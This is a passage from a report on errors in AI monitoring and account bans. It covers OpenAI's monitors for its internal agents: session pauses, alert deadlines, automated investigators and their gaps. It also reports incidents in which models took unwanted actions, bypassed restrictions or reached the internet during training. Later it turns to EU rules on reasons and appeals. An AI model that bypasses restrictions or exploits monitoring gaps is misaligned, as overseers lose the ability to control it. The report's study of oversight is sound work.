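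Employee reports don't help identify false positives, because a monitor that flagged every session would also flag every session an employee had reported. To find wrongful flags, OpenAI would have to start from the monitor's alerts and ask the employees concerned whether the agent had done what they wanted. Some would defend an agent that had broken a rule on their behalf, so a reviewer should also check the session against the rules.

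In September, OpenAI introduced a procedure for researchers to report misbehaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The procedure should produce a longer and better documented list of incidents, though still only of those that someone noticed.

### Reading a session afterwards or stopping it

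When a reviewer reads a finished session, a false alarm takes ten minutes of the reviewer's time, and the user may never hear of it. But if the alarm is right, the damage has already begun. Stopping the agent during the session can prevent more of the damage, but a mistaken stop leaves the user with unfinished work.

Suppose a serious breach causes damage worth 1,000 hours of work, and a reviewer who discovers it after the session can still save 200 of them. Ten minutes of reading is then worthwhile if the chance of a breach is above about 0.08%, or one in 1,200. Suppose also that stopping the agent would save 800 hours if the alarm is right and waste 20 hours if it is wrong. By the rule for containment in the first section, stopping is worthwhile only above

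20 / (20 + 800) ≈ 2.4%

On these invented figures, a session with a 1% chance of a breach deserves a reader but not a stop.

Reviewing an alert after the agent has acted also makes the verdict more reliable, because the reviewer can see what the agent did rather than guess what it would have done if it hadn't been stopped. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that safeguards that block actions limit what the company can learn about how its models would behave without them. The same limit makes false positives harder to count, because the earlier a monitor stops an agent, the less evidence reviewers have that the alert was false.

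OpenAI nevertheless wants to intervene sooner. In March its long-term plans already included checking actions before they run, as auto mode does.

### The paused session of July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had let some employees use an unreleased model that could work on a problem for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, so OpenAI withdrew access, built new safeguards and restored limited access some weeks before the article appeared on 20 July. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote that a well-loved system had been taken down "at expense to internal acceleration".

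One new safeguard is a monitor that tracks the whole sequence of actions in a session, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something the user would not have approved. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

This keeps the delay from a false alarm fairly short, provided the user is there. If the monitor pauses a session at seven in the evening and the user returns at nine the next morning, the agent loses 14 hours. Long sessions are also more likely to be wrongly paused at some point. If the monitor checked every half hour, with an independent 0.1% chance of a wrongful pause at each check, a one-hour job would have a 0.2% chance of being wrongly paused and a three-day job about 13%.

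The user knows the task better than a central reviewer does, but also wants it finished. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a user who has waited two days for a result has a stronger motive to approve than they did. The user also should not decide alone on a suspected breach of the company's own security, because the damage could affect everyone else.

OpenAI calls the first version of these safeguards "deliberately conservative" and says it has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It doesn't say how many interruptions there were or how it decided which were unnecessary. If it counted every session that a user resumed as a false alarm, tuning would gradually stop the monitor from flagging behaviour that users tolerated. To prevent this, someone other than the user would have to reread a sample of the resumed sessions before OpenAI used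 them for tuning.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Because the set contained only these cases, the test could not measure how often the monitor would pause harmless work. Replaying a few thousand ordinary sessions would have measured this.

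### A deadline for clearing an alarm

In August, OpenAI announced stricter rules for its own research. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the earlier monitoring had not covered every workload in which models used tools. OpenAI now aimed to produce an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity reaching the monitoring system. A suspected violation of a critical security boundary would trigger the highest-priority alert. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that staff then have 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false positive, and that OpenAI halts the process if they can't.

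Under this rule, an unresolved alarm counts as a real one. That is sensible when an agent may be attacking something, but it affects some kinds of harmless work more than others. A reviewer can clear a simple session in five minutes but may need hours to understand a complicated one. Wrongful halts will therefore tend to affect long, complicated jobs, which are often the ones where an interruption does the most harm. The deadline may also tempt staff to clear a real breach to save a valuable run.

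OpenAI should keep a separate record of the processes it halts only because time ran out. Counting them all as confirmed breaches would overstate the monitor's precision.

OpenAI's monitor correctly flagged the September incident after about 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) attributes the delay to a failure of the automatic shutdown.

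### More checks before a person sees the alert

When OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* on 29 October 2026, several automated reviewers examined a case before anyone received an alert. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the steps. A model reads the recent conversation at the end of each turn in the company's internal Codex sessions. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent looks at the remaining transcripts and can run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. For sensitive work, including internal Codex use, a further check compares the transcripts with network logs and records of past incidents. High-priority security alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

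These later checks add evidence that the first model didn't have. For example, the investigator can find out that a suspicious session belongs to an authorised evaluation, and a network log shows whether a connection took place. However, if an automated investigator wrongly dismisses a case, no person will normally see it.

For many other workloads, OpenAI starts with a cheaper filter that uses signals from inside the model and is designed to tolerate false alarms. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity cleared by this filter to the next check. If that sample contained ten real breaches, the filter would probably have missed about 200 in all. Internal Codex traffic skips the filter, so the sample can't be used to measure errors there. OpenAI also lists audits of current internal traffic among its tests, but NDTV Profit gives no false-alarm rate for any of the checks.

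False alarms affect training less than they affect employees' work. When the monitor flags an example during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, OpenAI keeps the example and leaves its reward unchanged. The company does this so that models don't learn to hide misconduct. A mistaken flag therefore doesn't change what the model learns, and training doesn't have to wait for the investigation.

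### Who may read the sessions

Agents' sessions can contain unreleased code, passwords and private messages. Because the monitor passes only suspicious cases to people, reviewers don't see most of their colleagues' work. But an audit for missed cases requires someone to read sessions the monitor didn't flag. Removing names and passwords first would protect employees, though it could remove details that auditors need to tell that an action was harmless, such as who owns a server. OpenAI could let a small group of auditors see the full records, and log each time an auditor opens one.

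The external version of the monitor covers select uses of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI doesn't routinely send cases flagged by this version to its own human reviewers, partly for privacy reasons. Where the software supports it, the monitor pauses the conversation and shows the user information about the alert. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but individual customers, who have no such team, have to judge the alerts themselves.

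## European rules on reasons, complaints and human decisions

Most of the reviews described so far are voluntary, but in the European Union some users also have a legal right to a reason for a restriction, a way to complain and, in certain cases, a decision by a person. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates services that carry or store what their users provide. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits fully automated decisions about people. A directive on platform work adds a stricter rule for drivers, couriers and others who get work through an app. None of the three has special rules for AI assistants, so the rights of a banned Claude user depend on how well the laws' general definitions fit such services.

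### What a statement of reasons must contain

Article 17 of the DSA requires a service that restricts a user to send a statement of reasons by the date the restriction begins. The duty covers removed or demoted content, stopped payments, and suspended or closed services or accounts. The statement must set out the facts behind the decision and disclose whether software detected the content or helped make the decision. It must also name the relevant law or contract term, explain why the content breaks it, and tell the user how to contest the decision.

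Anthropic's notice to Belo, which cited a "high volume of signals", would fall well short of the DSA's requirements. It named a policy but no rule within it, and gave no facts that the firm could check. Belo is Argentine and the DSA protects users in the EU, so the firm probably had no claim, but a company in Lyon that received the same email could ask for a fuller explanation.

Article 17 applies only if the service acts because information from the user is illegal or breaks its terms. That covers a ban for requesting malware, but it may not cover bans for reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, because these concern how or where someone uses the account. A provider could therefore argue that it owes no statement of reasons for such bans, which may make up a large share of Anthropic's total.

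### Why the DSA covers only parts of an AI assistant

The duties depend on the type of service. A *hosting service* stores information that users provide, at their request. An *online platform* is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public, unless doing so is only a minor feature of another service.

| DSA duty | Services that owe it |
|---|---|
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | All hosting services, including online platforms |
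| Internal complaint process (Article 20) | Online platforms, except micro and small firms |
| Out-of-court settlement (Article 21) | Online platforms, except micro and small firms |

An AI assistant combines several of these types. Saved conversations and uploaded files resemble hosting. A public gallery of user-built chatbots resembles an online platform because anyone can see it. A private conversation isn't shared with the public, and the model's answers aren't information that the user provided. So a user may be entitled to reasons for losing an account but not to a complaint process, depending on which feature led to the ban. The definitions don't make clear which rules apply when a provider bans a user over a private conversation and the account also gave access to public features.

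Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law, but doesn't list them in its overview. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* names ChatGPT itself, its search function, the catalogue of user-built GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. OpenAI may have chosen to report on more than the law requires, so the list doesn't prove that every ChatGPT user has the rights in Articles 20 and 21.

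Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU can receive a special status with further duties, such as assessing the risks they create for society. Anthropic calculated that it averaged well below that number in the six months to 31 October 2025.

### Complaints that software may not decide alone

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to an online platform, electronically and free of charge. The process must help them submit precise and well-supported complaints. A subscriber said that Google's appeal form for Antigravity had a checkbox and no field for context. Such a form would hardly meet that standard, although Antigravity is a programming tool and probably not an online platform. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must answer every complaint with reasons and mention the option of out-of-court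 settlement.

The platform must take these decisions under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Lawyers disagree about how much human work this requires. The most natural reading is that a person must look at each complaint. An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2024), a site about constitutional law, argues that the word "supervision" allows staff to oversee the system without examining every case. On that reading, a language model could reject an appeal under rules that a person had approved and occasionally checked, and the user might never reach anyone who had read the file.

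The volume of complaints explains why platforms would prefer this reading. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) cites a European Commission count of 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through platforms' own processes in the law's first two years. Reading each one for a minute would take 2.75 million hours. Platforms reversed about 30% of the contested decisions, nearly 50 million. That reversal rate is almost three times Anthropic's worldwide overturn rate for early 2026, but most of the Commission's cases presumably concerned single posts, and the users who contest a deleted post are a different group from those who appeal a ban.

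Article 23 requires platforms to suspend, after a warning, the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. This could stop resellers who appeal every ban from filling the queue, provided the platform can tell that the same person is behind the appeals.

### What the companies' DSA reports reveal

The DSA also requires services to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to a European Commission page. Online platforms must also report the number of complaints, their outcomes, and how long the decisions took. These figures could supply the error rate that Anthropic's worldwide totals lack.

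Anthropic's first such report covers May to December 2025. Its overview omits the error rate and the numbers of complaints and reversals, which belong in a separate spreadsheet with a format set by the Commission. The company cautions that this format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. The overview describes the measures Anthropic counts, which include its classifiers, action against accounts, and the blocking of web addresses by an outside search provider at Anthropic's direction. A total that adds blocked addresses to closed accounts would be of little use for measuring wrongful bans.

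The counting rules in OpenAI's cover letter can mislead readers in a similar way. The company records warnings under the heading for suspensions of the service, although a warned user loses nothing at first. It also counts each measure separately, so removing one item and closing the account behind it count as two. If OpenAI warned 900 people and suspended 100, 20 of them by mistake, dividing the 20 mistakes by all 1,000 recorded measures would give an error rate of 2%, when the rate for suspensions was 20%.

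### What an outside body finds when it looks again

A user who disagrees with an online platform's decision can take the dispute to a settlement body that a national regulator has certified. Under Article 21, the user chooses the body and pays nothing or a nominal fee. Both sides must cooperate in good faith, but the body can't impose its decision. The user may still go to court.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the twelve months to March 2026. The centre handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, but not about AI assistants. It received more than 24,000 disputes, could accept about 12,400 of them, and made more than 10,200 decisions. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the platform applied its own rules correctly. It could do this in nearly 3,000 cases, and disagreed with the platform in 59%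 of them.

That figure mixes two opposite errors, because many people complain about posts that a platform refused to remove.

| Dispute | Decisions after review | Platform overturned | Error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content removed | nearly 600 | 52% | False positive |
| Account suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% | False positive |
| Content left up | more than 2,100 | 63% | False negative |

Without the last group, the rate drops to just under half. These percentages don't measure how often platforms err overall, because people bring only the decisions they object to. The centre also has an interest in showing that platforms need outside review. But its staff didn't work for the platforms and read the evidence, so these overturns are better evidence of error than a company's unexplained reversals.

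In the other 72% of its decisions, the centre never saw the content. If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default. Counting those cases as overturned would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88% and make it as meaningless as the rate after Google's bulk unban. A default decision may not help the user, because the platform can ignore it.

This problem affects account suspensions most. The centre accepted more than 5,000 such disputes but could review fewer than 150. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases about Facebook and Instagram. Some platforms told the centre that they couldn't find the content, or sent the text of the user's profile instead. The centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but when a monitor bans an account for a pattern across thousands of requests, there is no such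 post. A settlement body for AI accounts would need connection records, classifier results and perhaps private conversations.

The process is also slow. The centre took 65 days on average to reach a decision, so a freelancer who relied on a suspended account would probably have replaced it or lost customers before hearing the result.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right, whatever the type of service, not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A ban that ends a paid contract might qualify, but rerouting one answer to a weaker model would hardly do so. The right belongs to individuals, so a company that loses its account can't invoke it for itself, although it can be a user under the DSA.

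The article allows automated decisions when they are necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, when a law authorises them, or when the person has given explicit consent. The GDPR's preamble mentions preventing fraud and tax evasion as purposes for which a law might authorise them. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

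A provider would probably rely on the contract exception and argue that it can't protect its service if people must approve every ban. Anthropic's worldwide numbers make the argument plausible. Reviewing the 11.4 million bans of early 2026 at ten minutes each would take 1.9 million hours, or more than 2,200 full-time reviewers for the half-year. Reviewing the 398,000 appeals at the same rate would take about 80 reviewers. Software could therefore make the first decision and people could handle the objections, which is close to what the exception requires. However, "necessary" is a strict standard, and a provider that could cheaply have a person check the bans of long-standing customers would find it hard to justify skipping that check.

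### The Uber drivers and the symbolic review

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the process as Uber presented it. Software called ERAF compared drivers' activity with dozens of rules and flagged possible fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they were to look at facts beyond the software's signal before confirming or ruling out fraud. WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)* adds that the two employees had to agree.

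As described, this review is stricter than most in the earlier sections, and a lower court had accepted it in 2021. The appeal court did not, at least for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or asked for their side. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* places the review in Kraków. The court found that Uber had not shown it to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", and therefore treated the decisions as solely automated. The decisions had legal effects because they ended Uber's agreements with the drivers, who also lost their income from the app.

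The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, and the court considered it plausible that a person had really taken part in the decision.

With an interview, the second check includes evidence that the fraud signal lacks, such as a driver's explanation that he cancelled a series of trips because his phone was broken. A court can infer little from the number of reviewers about whether they could have reached a different decision.

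Uber might have strengthened its case with records of how often the team had rejected the software's signal and why. A high rate of agreement would not have been conclusive, because reviewers should often agree with accurate software, but they can also agree out of habit, as Anthropic's testers did when they approved most of the dangerous commands put before them. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the European data protection authorities' guidelines, which require the person who intervenes to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

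The ruling is a limited precedent because it rested on what Uber had failed to demonstrate, and the court did not find that the drivers were innocent. A company with the same two reviewers but better records might win. Anthropic told Belo that its team had reviewed the signals before the ban. Under the Amsterdam court's approach, a provider making this claim about an individual customer would have to show what the team had examined and how the team could have changed the result.

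According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing* (2023), an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties for its lack of transparency about automated firing, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority. The Dutch authority objected that no human had taken part in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent suspensions for low customer ratings. Uber disputes the decision and said it would appeal. In a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it said the fraud suspensions were usually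 brief and that it never permanently closed such accounts without human review.

If the fine is upheld on appeal, it will matter for every company that contains first and reviews afterwards. The calculation in the first section favoured a short automatic pause because a mistake does little harm. But for a driver who lives on each day's fares, even a short suspension can legally count as a significant effect. A company could still pause such an account automatically if one of the exceptions applied and someone was ready to hear the driver.

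### The stricter rule for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 removes much of this uncertainty for people who work through an app. Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The rule has no exception for contracts or consent, and it covers the self-employed. The platform must have enough trained staff with the power to override its software, and it may not dismiss or discipline them for using that power, even if they clear many flagged drivers.

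Article 11 requires the platform to give written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise and well-supported answer. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

The rule makes some security measures more expensive, because the platform needs someone on duty to suspend a driver's account if a thief takes it over at three in the morning. The rule doesn't cover people who only use an AI system for their work. A freelance programmer who loses access to Claude Code may lose as much income as a suspended courier, but the directive doesn't apply because Anthropic doesn't organise the programmer's work.

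Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, a worker normally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company. A courier there would have to use the GDPR instead and argue about whether a review was meaningful.

### Explaining a ban to a possible abuser

Uber told the Amsterdam court that an explanation would help fraudsters get around its checks and competitors copy them. The worry is reasonable, because if a provider reveals that 500 requests an hour trigger a ban, a reseller will stay just under that limit. Anthropic made a related point about its hidden restrictions on Fable 5, which was that a safeguard people can probe has to be broader and so catches more harmless users.

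But withholding reasons hurts innocent users more than organised abusers. A reseller with 200 accounts can move half of them to a new proxy, wait a week and compare how many stay active in each group. Someone with one account can't do this and has to guess what to deny. If Google had told vrbarros, the Antigravity user with the quota extension, that his account had sent requests from outside the product, he would have known where to look. Abusers would have learned nothing that Google hadn't already announced.

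The law mostly deals with the risk that abusers will learn from an explanation by limiting how detailed it must be. Article 17 of the DSA requires reasons that are as precise as is reasonably possible and sufficient for the user to contest the decision. A provider can therefore identify the rule, the period and the kind of activity without revealing a threshold. It can omit the statement of reasons altogether for deceptive commercial content sent in high volume, such as spam from networks of fake accounts, or if it has no electronic contact details for the user. The DSA has no general exception for abusers who might learn from the reasons. A provider that mistakes a customer for a spammer may also wrongly withhold the reasons, even though wrongly flagged customers need them most.

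Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. Dutch law allows a company to refuse such a request where this is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The Amsterdam court accepted that trade secrets could limit the answer, but it did not accept them as a reason to give no answer. Metikoš explains that the companies had to disclose, at an aggregated level, which factors counted and how heavily, so that drivers could understand the reasons. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about credit checks, that a company claiming secrecy has to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

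Metikoš criticises another part of the Amsterdam ruling. The court limited this right to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so the driver who had been interviewed had no right to learn how the software assessed him. Under this reading, a company can avoid explaining its algorithm by adding a real reviewer, even if the decision still rests mainly on the algorithm's score. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted such a request even though the decision had not been fully automated. Under the DSA, a hosting service must give its users reasons whether software or a person made the decision.
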